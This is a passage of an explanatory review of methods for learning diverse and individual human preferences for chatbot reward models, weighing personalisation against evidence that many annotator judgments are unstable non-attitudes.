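Suppose 100 people each compare answers A and B once, and 50 pick A. Perhaps nobody cares and everyone picked at random, in which case a chatbot could give either answer. Or perhaps 50 people firmly want A and the other 50 firmly want B, in which case either answer will disappoint half the chatbot's users. Asking the same 100 people a second time would distinguish the two cases, but collecting one choice each from more people would not.

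| | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Two opposed camps | 50 | 50 | 0 |

To put this more generally, let $p$ be the probability that a particular person picks A. Single anonymous choices reveal only the average of $p$ across people. Two choices by each person also reveal how widely $p$ varies:

$$\text{variance of } p = (\text{share who pick A both times}) - (\text{share who pick A on one occasion})^2$$

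The variance between people is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 if nobody has a preference, and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 if there are two equal, opposed camps. It also equals half the gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with someone else. An annotator who repeats only 68% of their own choices may still differ from other annotators, in which case they would match them less than 68% of the time.

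Even two answers per person may not be enough to show how people's preferences differ. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B twice, and 35 pick A both times, 35 pick B both times and 30 switch. These results fit two explanations. There could be two equal camps whose members pick their favourite 82% of the time, or 20 people could always want A, 20 could always want B, and 60 could have no preference and choose at random. If each person made ten choices, we would expect about 13 people to choose the same way every time under the first explanation and about 40 under the second.

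People who see the same pair of responses ten times will remember which one they chose, so researchers usually ask each person about different pairs and assume that the same preferences explain all of that person's choices. This assumption is reasonable for someone who likes short answers on any topic, but riskier for someone whose tolerance of offensive speech depends on whom it offends.

### A range of scores for each answer

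Many datasets don't record who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for such data. It needs only the anonymous comparisons that developers already use to train a pooled reward model, but it gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. The range is meant to account for hidden context, which is whatever influenced the annotators but isn't recorded in the data.

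In one version, the reward model produces an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and these determine the predicted choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each score in a fixed, evenly spaced set, such as 1 to 10. The chance that A wins is the total probability of all combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Developers train both versions with the usual penalty.

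This does not solve the problem of the 50/50 split, because if A and B have the same average score, the formula gives 50% whatever their spreads. The model can learn about spread only from comparisons with other answers. Suppose A scores one point higher than C on average. If the combined spread (the square root in the formula) is 0.5, A should win 98% of the time, and if it is 2, A should win 69% of the time. Over many comparisons, the model will assign a wide spread to an answer that often loses to answers with much lower averages, if the assumed bell curve is roughly right.

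Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the ranges with a statistic called $r^2$, the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. The rest comes from information missing from the data. They tested the method on the Anthropic dataset, whose real annotators were told to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness. With the first version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets without labels, which correctly indicated that information was missing. Developers can also score an answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer some standard strongly condemns gets a low score. With the second version, using the lowest 1% of the range reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the dangerous answer scored higher to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for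 an ordinary pooled model. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the pooled model.

A low $r^2$ can't show whether people want different things or are inconsistent, because the method counts both as missing information. Even the harmlessness judgments alone left 23% of the variation unexplained.

Distributional preference learning also doesn't track who holds which preference. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) show why this can matter in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose one group gives A and B 10 points each and C nothing, and a second group of the same size gives A and B nothing and C 10 points. Each option then gets 10 points from half the people and nothing from the other half. A system that delivers A and then B gives the first group 20 points and the second group nothing, while one that delivers B and then C gives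 both groups 10. The method cannot distinguish these two systems. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters less for a single chatbot answer, where the risk depends only on the range of scores for that answer.

Their alternative is to learn a whole set of reward functions from anonymous comparisons. The method starts with many random candidates and goes through the comparisons in random order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each one. If none agrees, it keeps them all and moves on. The remaining candidate joins a new set, and the process repeats with a new random order until the set is full. Small random changes to this set produce the next round of candidates. Because different orders put different people's choices first, the set can end up with a candidate for each group. The supporting proof assumes that nobody makes mistakes, but real annotators do, so some candidates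 may fit a collection of mistakes that no person would endorse.

### Learning one person's preferences from a few choices

If developers know which choices came from the same person, they can try to learn what that person wants. Supporters of this approach argue that developers can train a reward model mostly on everyone's choices combined, and use each person's choices only to learn how that person differs. This is their answer to the objection that developers would never have enough data from one person, because training a reward model takes thousands of comparisons and few people would make more than a handful.

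In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues learn these differences with a hidden variable, $z$, a short list of numbers that represents whatever distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. A network called the encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and estimates $z$, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the score $r(A, z)$ of an answer can differ from person to person. In training, the encoder estimates $z$ from some of an annotator's choices, and the reward model uses it to predict another choice by the same annotator. A penalty discourages detail in $z$ that the predictions don't need. The researchers don't specify what the numbers in $z$ mean. A new user answers between two and eight questions, the encoder estimates their $z$,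 and the reward model uses it to score new answers for them.

The developer can choose these questions by how much they reveal about the user. If everyone prefers A to B, the developer learns nothing by asking a new user to compare them. In a simulated robot task, Poddar and colleagues got the same performance with half as many questions by choosing the ones expected to most reduce uncertainty about $z$.

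The test of variational preference learning on text used UltraFeedback, a public set of scored answers, and two types of created user. One type always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The test left out every pair of answers on which all users agreed or had no preference, so a pooled model could hardly do better than chance. The pooled model was right 49.8% of the time and variational preference learning 74.8%. With four types of user, they were right 53.5% and 61.5% of the time. A smaller test about pets gives a better idea of the gain when people agree about most things. On the full dataset for that test, the pooled model was right 94.9% of the time and variational preference learning 100%.

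Real people would also answer the opening questions inconsistently. To imitate this, Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the users' answers, and their method still beat the pooled model. A quarter is close to the error rate of about 20% that is consistent with people repeating 68% of their choices. When the researchers reversed half the answers, which left no information about the user, their method did no better than the pooled model.

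In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) found that the method could fail in a more basic way in simulated driving and robot tasks. It could suffer from posterior collapse, in which the hidden variable stops carrying any information about the person. The reward model then predicts much the same scores for everybody, as it would if it pooled their preferences. Earlier work had found the same failure in language models.

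*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces what developers must learn about each person still further. It describes each person as a mixture of $K$ prototypes, which are typical patterns of preference learned from the pooled data. Each person has $K$ non-negative weights that add up to 1. In one version of PAL, a person's score for an answer is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores. Suppose answer A scores 0.2 under a "brief" prototype and 0.9 under a "detailed" one, while answer B scores 0.8 and 0.1. For a person who is 25% brief and 75% detailed, A scores 0.725 and B scores 0.275.

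For a new user, the prototypes stay fixed and the model learns only the weights. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of the model, that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with $K$. Without prototypes, it would grow with the length of the list of numbers that represents an answer, which is usually much larger than $K$. But the proof requires the number of people to grow with the square of that length, so it guarantees that a few comparisons per person are enough only when many people take part.

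One test of PAL used summaries of Reddit posts, in a dataset where one set of users always preferred longer summaries and a smaller set always preferred shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted new users' choices correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for P-DPO, an earlier method of personalisation. This comparison rather favours PAL, because P-DPO treats all new users alike. For users whose choices were in the training data, PAL's accuracy was 92.8% and P-DPO's was about 91.1%.

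The table shows these results alongside those from two other tests of PAL, both based on people's choices between computer-generated images. One used the original choices. In the other, the researchers added red or blue filters to many of the images and invented one group of users who liked red and another who liked blue.

| Method and test | Whose preferences | Baseline without personalisation | With the method |
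|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning, two types of user | Simulated | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Variational preference learning, four types of user | Simulated | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| PAL, summaries, new users | Simulated | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| PAL, images with colour filters | Partly simulated | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| PAL, original images | Real | 68.0% | 70.0% |

Only the smallest gain comes entirely from real people, and it may have little to do with differences between them. Chen and colleagues note that PAL beats the earlier model on the original images with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same scores. They attribute this to the data, which had little variety because annotators followed strict written criteria and a few of them made a disproportionate share of the choices. If this explanation is right, the result isn't evidence that people want the same images. But the claim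 that ten answers are enough rests on simulated users who differ in one obvious way. Accuracy dropped when the number of user types rose from two to four, which suggests that real people, who differ in many ways at once, would have to answer more questions.

PAL also cannot represent someone whose preferences lie outside the range of its prototypes. If its prototypes all come from people who want the chatbot to settle an argument one way or the other, no mixture of them will describe a user who wants it to refuse to take part. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user appear.

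### Separate rewards for groups, and one model for everyone

A developer may know what different people want and still have to release a single model. For this situation, Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts annotators into groups and then trains one language model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible.

The sorting needs several choices from each identified annotator, but no information about their age, religion or nationality. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives their choices the highest combined probability. For example, if one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.504. If another gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the product is 0.072, and the annotator joins the first model's group. Each reward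 model then trains on its own group's choices, and the two steps repeat until no annotator changes groups. In a test with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, every user was in the right group after the fourth round.

At each training step, the method estimates how much reward each group gets from the language model's current answers, then adjusts the model in favour of the group with the lowest estimate. This follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a decision by how the worst-off person fares.

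In a small test on film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, but if 80% had wanted long reviews and 20% short ones, no single review could have satisfied both groups.

In the larger tests, GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. For one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's. A pooled model trained on a 10 to 1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%, so MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's figure by about 15 points without lowering the majority's. A pooled model trained on equal numbers from each group came closer, at 56.0% and 52.0%. For the other two pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF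 beat the balanced pooled model by only 1 to 3 points, and each test used 50 prompts, so one prompt changes a result by about 2 points. Much of the benefit could therefore come from giving the groups equal weight, which a developer can do only after working out who belongs to which group.

It is also hard to decide which group is worst off. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score in one group's reward model would make that group look better off without changing the model's predictions. Poddar and colleagues ran into a related problem, because their rewards had very different scales for different users. They replaced each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer the answer to other answers in the data, which is in effect a Borda count for one person. These probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, but that doesn't show that the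 same difference matters equally to everyone.

### Describing a person's values in words

One objection to sorting people into groups is that the developer is stereotyping them. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) share this worry in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, since members of a group disagree with one another and a model of the group can hide those differences. They argue for modelling individuals with value profiles instead. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, which is a short, plain-language description of what that person cares about. A profile of Ines, who tolerates offensive speech more than most people, might describe her as putting open debate ahead of protecting people from insult, and objecting mainly to threats.

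In this method, a language model reads a sample of a person's past ratings and writes the profile. A second model then reads the profile and a new question, and predicts how that person will answer. The researchers trained only the second model. This keeps the profiles readable, because the first model never learns to encode information in odd wording that only the second can use. The researchers used half of the people in each dataset for training and the other half for testing.

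Sorensen and colleagues measured how much a profile reveals by comparing the prediction penalty with and without it. Suppose that the second model gives a person's actual rating a probability of 0.50 with no information about them, 0.70 with their past ratings and 0.64 with only the profile. The penalties, again negative logarithms, are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.45. The past ratings reduce the penalty by 0.34 and the profile by 0.25, so the profile keeps about 73% of the useful information in the past ratings.

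The researchers ran this test on six datasets. On the four largest, which cover American opinion surveys, hate speech, the safety of chatbot conversations and moral judgments, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information in past ratings. Most of the ratings came from real people, so this is better evidence of lasting individual differences than any test with simulated users. The results were much less certain for PRISM, the dataset closest to chatbot training, because the researchers had only about 8,000 ratings.

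They respond to the concern about stereotyping by saying that a profile is based on what a person did rather than who they are. Demographic details such as age and sex usually added little to the predictions, except in the opinion surveys, where political affiliation was highly informative. The profiles may still lead to stereotyping. A language model that infers from five ratings that someone is a traditional conservative may add opinions that the person has never expressed. Because the profile is in plain language, the person can read and correct it, which they can't do with a list of numbers. An inferred profile might also reveal beliefs that the person would rather keep private.

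Partly for that reason, Sorensen and colleagues also tested a small set of shared profiles, assigning each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. Two shared profiles kept 51% of the useful information in the opinion surveys and 60% in the chatbot safety data, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Shared profiles kept much less on hate speech and moral judgments. Where a few profiles are enough, a handful of ratings could place a new person fairly well, so the objection about sparse data is less serious for those questions.

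Sorensen has since worked on the model that makes the predictions. Sorensen's dissertation reports that ordinary training to follow instructions makes language models worse at adopting a particular person's judgments. To correct this, Sorensen trained models on more than 40 datasets in which the right answer depends on whose judgments the model has just seen.

### Anonymous crowds and coherent personas

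In 2026, Kalra and colleagues tried to reduce the human data needed still further. Their method uses comparisons from a crowd whose members' identities were never recorded. It represents each behaviour, such as a stretch of simulated driving, as a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. It then extracts a few main directions from these differences using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. One direction might correspond to driving faster and another to keeping to the right-hand lane. A new user answers a few questions, and the method weights each direction, together with its opposite, by how well it predicts the answers.

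This is consistent with the lesson of the 50/50 split, because reversing an annotator's choice changes the sign of the difference but not the direction along which it varies. In its standard form, the analysis would therefore find the same directions in a crowd split into two equal camps as in a crowd that didn't care. It identifies ways people could differ, but only the linked answers from the new user show what anyone wants. Kalra and colleagues report that the method predicted new users' choices more accurately than variational preference learning and took much less computation to train, but they tested it on simulated driving and robots, not text.

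Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, go further and start with no human judgments. They assume that a language model has already learned a good deal about what various groups think. For each persona, such as a country or a political party, the method starts with random answers to a set of questions. It changes the answers one at a time and generally keeps a change if it makes the whole set easier for the language model to predict. The model then uses the final answers as examples when it answers new questions for that persona.

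With a large model, these invented examples worked about as well as examples based on human answers. Accuracy on new questions was 71.7% against 71.2% for countries, and 81.9% against 81.0% for American political groups. To find out why, Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of examples that was equally accurate but less consistent. With these, accuracy was about 8 points lower for both countries and political groups. They conclude that it matters more for the examples to be coherent than for each one to be correct.

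The objection about stereotyping is strongest here because the correct answer in these tests was the group's most common answer, so a caricature of the typical Republican would score very well. Searching for the most coherent set of answers also seems likely to make groups look more uniform than they are. The method gave no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the model's training text covers some populations poorly. They found that asking people the questions on which the model was least certain helped more than asking the same number of arbitrary ones. This could correct mistaken predictions about what most Nigerians think, but the predictions would still leave out Nigerians who disagree with most others.

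### Whether these methods learn values or style

All of these methods are trained to predict choices, and the easiest differences to predict may have little to do with values. In the Reddit test, the hidden difference between users was the length of summary they liked. Differences over length also contributed to around 40% of the disagreements between human annotators that Zhang and colleagues examined. A hidden variable that separated people who like short answers from people who like long ones could improve accuracy considerably without capturing any difference in values.

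Giving people answers of the length they want is still worthwhile, as supporters can point out, but it doesn't justify the larger claims for these methods. Poddar and colleagues, for instance, introduce theirs as a response to the range of social, moral and political values that people hold. The users in their experiments care about either helpfulness or honesty, which is closer to such values than a preference about length, but these users are simulated.

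Researchers can separate style from values by controlling what people compare. If both answers in every pair have the same length and tone but take different positions, a taste for brevity can't explain the choices. Researchers could then estimate someone's hidden variable from their choices about free speech and see whether it predicts their choices about assisted dying. Chen and colleagues similarly mixed filtered and unfiltered images so that PAL could not succeed by using colour alone. A prediction test would still not show whether people are happier with the answers they get. Testing that takes an experiment with real users, such as PRISM-X.

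The work on value profiles avoids part of the problem. People who answer a survey question about politics choose from a fixed list of opinions, and no option is better written than another, so style is unlikely to explain why their earlier answers predict their later ones. Ratings of toxic language are harder to interpret. A model may improve its predictions just by learning that one annotator calls almost everything toxic and another almost nothing. That difference could reflect how much they care about protecting people from abuse, or only how they use the scale.

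## The view that many recorded disagreements are not differences in values

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before developers pool people's judgments or tailor a model to each person, they should check whether those people had a preference when they answered. If an annotator had no view and moved the slider anyway, a personalised model would learn a preference that never existed. The criticism therefore applies to supporters of both personalisation and pooling, since both usually treat every recorded judgment as a preference and argue only about how to combine them.

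### Answers without opinions

Social scientists have had the same doubt about surveys since the 1960s. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined the answers of Americans who were asked the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people changed their answers so often that they could almost have been choosing at random. Converse later called these answers non-attitudes, and the term now covers any answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later research suggesting that people give such answers because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" is an option.

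Other people form a preference only while answering. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed evidence that people rank the same options differently depending on how researchers ask for their preference. Someone might choose a 90% chance of winning $10 over a 10% chance of winning $90, but ask a higher price to sell the riskier bet. AI developers face the same problem, because some collect comparisons and others collect scores. People also choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

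Preferences that people construct in this way can be short-lived. In experiments by Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted as they worked towards a decision, but the shifts faded within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. The result also suggests that people had a baseline to return to.

Some reversals may come from random error alone. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out which combinations of choices and valuations could come from people with stable preferences who make random errors. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers a safe option, and people find it harder to state a value precisely than to choose. Then 80% might choose the safe option while only 60% put a higher value on it, even though nobody's preference has changed. In two sets of experiments, 80% to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. However,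 the fit was often poor once the analysis accounted for each person's stated valuation, so random error may not explain everything.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories and suggest how developers could recognise and handle each one.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | The annotator scores the same item very differently at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
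| Constructed preference | A preference formed while answering and shaped by what is salient | The score changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A slip or a misunderstanding of the task | The score makes no sense, or depends on the order of the options | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | An attitude the annotator holds, even if it is not fully settled | The score is stable over time and across wordings, and fits the annotator's related answers and behaviour | Use it for training |

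The basic test is to ask the annotator again, either by repeating an identical item on another occasion (a test-retest check) or by putting the same request in different words (a framing check). For two-way choices, the score is the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same answer, and a score near 50% is no better than chance. Neither check can detect stable differences in how annotators interpret a word.

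The categories overlap because people who have no view and people who form one on the spot both give unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues separate the two categories by judging whether the material gives anyone a reason to have a preference. They also accept that a constructed preference can be useful. If an annotator picks answer A in 75% of contexts, developers can justify training on this as a weak preference for A.

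### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Some PRISM participants happened to rate near-identical material more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 136 of them (20%) the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

However, many of the 136 pairs do not show anyone changing their mind. In 71 of them, the person had seen two different answers, nearly always to exactly the same question, and may have liked one more. The other 65 involved identical answers, which came from the same model in only 44 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues report this breakdown for the inconsistent pairs but not for all 683, so the figures do not show how often people give identical answers the same score.

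They also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a different count, because an appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent. The larger count probably includes pairs of different models' answers to the same opening question. PRISM's 8,011 conversations each began with up to four answers, which gives at most about 48,000 such pairs. Participants were supposed to score those answers differently if they preferred one to another.

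The 44 identical cases are better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the non-attitudes, a participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In one of the constructed preferences, a participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers chose that category because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

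The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so it does not mean that most annotators' answers are non-attitudes. It is also weak evidence about values, because all 25 non-attitudes involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, or questions of fact. Only four of the 44 cases involved a contested value, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They used each case's content to decide its category, so the link between content and category that they cite is not independent support for their scheme.

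Some participants may also have had reasons the coders couldn't see. A person who gives a polite "You're welcome" 100 in one place and 50 in another may be rating the whole conversation. Four of the nine examples Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the slider started in the middle and the participant didn't move it.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

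In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings, each from one person. In 240 of these (36%), the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

This figure also exaggerates inconsistency. Only three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as worse, for example because it asked for pupils' personal details and not just their grades. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator rated the prompt they expected to be worse more than 15 points higher, and the researchers class those ratings as consistent in their appendix.

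The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated one of the reactor questions 100 and the other 0.

The app questions had almost the same average rating, 48 and 49, as we would expect if individuals wavered in both directions. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so annotators tended to shift the same way. Superficial wording may have swayed them, or they may have seen a real difference. One request includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other is about how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like an engineer's aim. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and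 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what would happen if developers removed inconsistent annotators. For this they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of the annotator's ratings}}$$

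If someone's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 200, and random groups of their ratings have an average variance of 800, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary as much within the theme as across all themes, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1.

The measure is a poor substitute for asking the same question repeatedly, because the prompts within a theme differ. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt 90 will have a low ratio, while one who gives 10 to a question about avoiding risks and 95 to a request for methods may have a high ratio, even though the second annotator may have read the prompts more carefully.

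When the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half's average rating was 13.2 points higher than the other half's, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount, not by the full 13.2 points the researchers report.

Some verdicts would flip even if a developer removed annotators at random. If 52 out of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority against that verdict about a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues compared all annotators with the more consistent half and the less consistent half, but not with a random half. In their appendix, the verdicts on 17 prompts flipped when they drew small panels only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they used only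 the less consistent half.

Filtering may also remove people with unusual but real views. Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average rating. Carelessness could cause this, because someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, which looks permissive where attentive annotators average 70. But some annotators may sincerely believe that many questions on sensitive themes are harmless and that each should be judged separately. A developer who removed both groups would make the training data stricter without having decided that stricter standards were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

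### Moral judgments over two weeks

Researchers can measure instability more directly by planning repeats in advance. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 cases per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

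In the larger of two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, with 52 people included in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer to easy cases at least 99% of the time. On three controversial cases, they gave a different answer from their usual one 12% to 14% of the time on average. Only five people answered every repeated case the same way each time. The researchers also cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment.

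People do not seem to change their answers because they rush. On one controversial case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They changed their answers more often when the two patients were closely matched by their own standards. The researchers measured this by estimating from each person's choices how much weight they gave to facts such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, then comparing the two patients' total scores.

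*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often on harder cases. They were the most persistent of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks, so people in general may be less consistent.

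People's judgments of chatbots may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one answer much better than another favoured it again in only 34 of 46 comparisons three days later.

### Error or a change of mind

A person who answers differently the second time may have made a mistake or reconsidered. Researchers can begin to separate the two if they ask the same question at least three times. If people have fixed opinions but sometimes slip at random, their answers from any two sessions will match equally often, however far apart the sessions are. If instead nobody slips but 20% of people change sides between consecutive sessions, answers from neighbouring sessions will match 80% of the time, but answers from the first and third will match only 68%.

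Keswani and colleagues found slight signs of such drift. They fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and the models for two sessions agreed a little less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). For the 153 least steady participants, a model fitted to the first session also made more errors on later choices than on earlier ones, which random slips alone would not cause. The researchers also measured how far these participants' priorities had shifted, and the total rose strongly from session to session. This result is less persuasive because the measure adds up squared changes, so it can only rise, even if someone's estimated priorities fluctuate around the same point.

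A person's choices can drift even if their values stay the same. As the study went on, many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should follow their later choices. Or they may have grown tired and stopped considering the other facts, in which case their earlier choices are a better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

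### Stable differences behind unstable answers

Supporters of personalisation can accept that people waver but argue that they still differ from one another. *Belief Systems Today*, a later assessment of Converse's legacy, similarly argues that attitudes people hold with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes.

The kidney studies support this reply. In one of the controversial cases that Boerstler and colleagues used, patient A would gain 25 years of life and could work 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week and had waited two years longer. Participants chose A 63% of the time, so two people would agree about 53% of the time. The reported figures on steadiness imply that one person's answers would match about 80% of the time. In the other two controversial cases, two people would agree about 50% and 60% of the time, and one person's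 answers would again match about 80% of the time. The variance between people is half the gap between these rates, or 0.11 to 0.15. This is around half the variance of 0.25 that two equal and firmly opposed camps would produce.

With enough questions, researchers can measure a stable difference even if each answer is unreliable. Suppose that people's answers to any two questions on a theme have a correlation of $r$. The reliability of a person's average over $n$ questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

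$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.2, the reliability is 0.56 with five questions and 0.83 with twenty. But if people have no attitudes on the theme, $r$ is 0 and asking more questions doesn't raise the reliability.

Keswani and colleagues also found that models trained on one person's choices predicted that person better than a model trained on everyone's, even for the participants whose choices were least stable. But the individual models were small networks built for the task, while the shared model was GPT-2, an old language model, so some of the advantage may come from the type of model rather than the training data.

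People can differ in lasting ways even when a developer can't work out what a particular person wants. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that people in PRISM differed stably in what they rewarded, but that estimates for individuals from short histories were poorly reproducible. The second finding is a problem for claims that a method can learn someone's preferences from two to eight questions.

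### Whether a better model of noise is enough

Defenders of standard methods can reply that better statistics would absorb the instability. For example, a developer could give each annotator $i$ a steadiness score $k_i$ in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_i(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, an annotator with a $k_i$ of 3 picks A 95% of the time, and one with a $k_i$ of 0 picks A half the time. The reward model would learn almost nothing from the second annotator, and Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to treat non-attitudes the same way. The formula also predicts that people will waver over close calls, as they did in the kidney studies. Keswani and colleagues take the link between difficulty and wavering as a sign that instability is not just random noise, but random error would produce the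 same link.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer that their categories need different treatment, not just different noise levels. Annotators with no view reveal nothing about their values, but annotators who are sensitive to wording reveal something if the wording stays the same. They add that a standard noise model deals poorly with errors that lean in one direction, as the permissive ratings in PluriHarms seem to.

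A developer could add terms for each annotator's leniency and for the effect of wording, but the wording term is only useful if annotators have judged the same request in several wordings. The steadiness score can also make a consistent annotator look random. If someone always prefers the shorter answer, and length is unrelated to the shared score $r$, the model will give that annotator's choices no weight. Repeating questions would reveal the annotator's consistency.

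The noise-model reply therefore requires much the same data that Ghafouri and colleagues ask developers to collect. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even with 20, an annotator whose true repeat rate is 80% would score 70% or lower about one time in five. Excluding everyone who scored 70% or lower would remove many such annotators by chance, so it is safer to give inconsistent annotators less weight than to remove them.

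## The view that values must be learned from people's reasons

A developer can repeat a question to find out whether an annotator's answer is stable, but not why the annotator gives it. Suppose two people reliably prefer the chatbot answer that tells a pregnant teenager to talk to her parents. One thinks parents have authority over their children, and the other doesn't want her to face the decision alone. If the next teenager has violent parents, these two people will probably want different answers. Some researchers conclude that developers should ask people for their reasons and train models on those. They also expect people's reasons to differ less than their opinions, so that some apparent conflicts of values shrink once people explain themselves.

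### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the philosophical case for this view. They call the usual approach to alignment "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of values. They object that a preference only orders two options. The ordering might reflect habit, liking, or a considered judgment that one option is better, and it doesn't show what makes that option better. Philosophers call a concept this bare "thin", as opposed to "thick" concepts such as honesty or health, which describe something as well as praise it.

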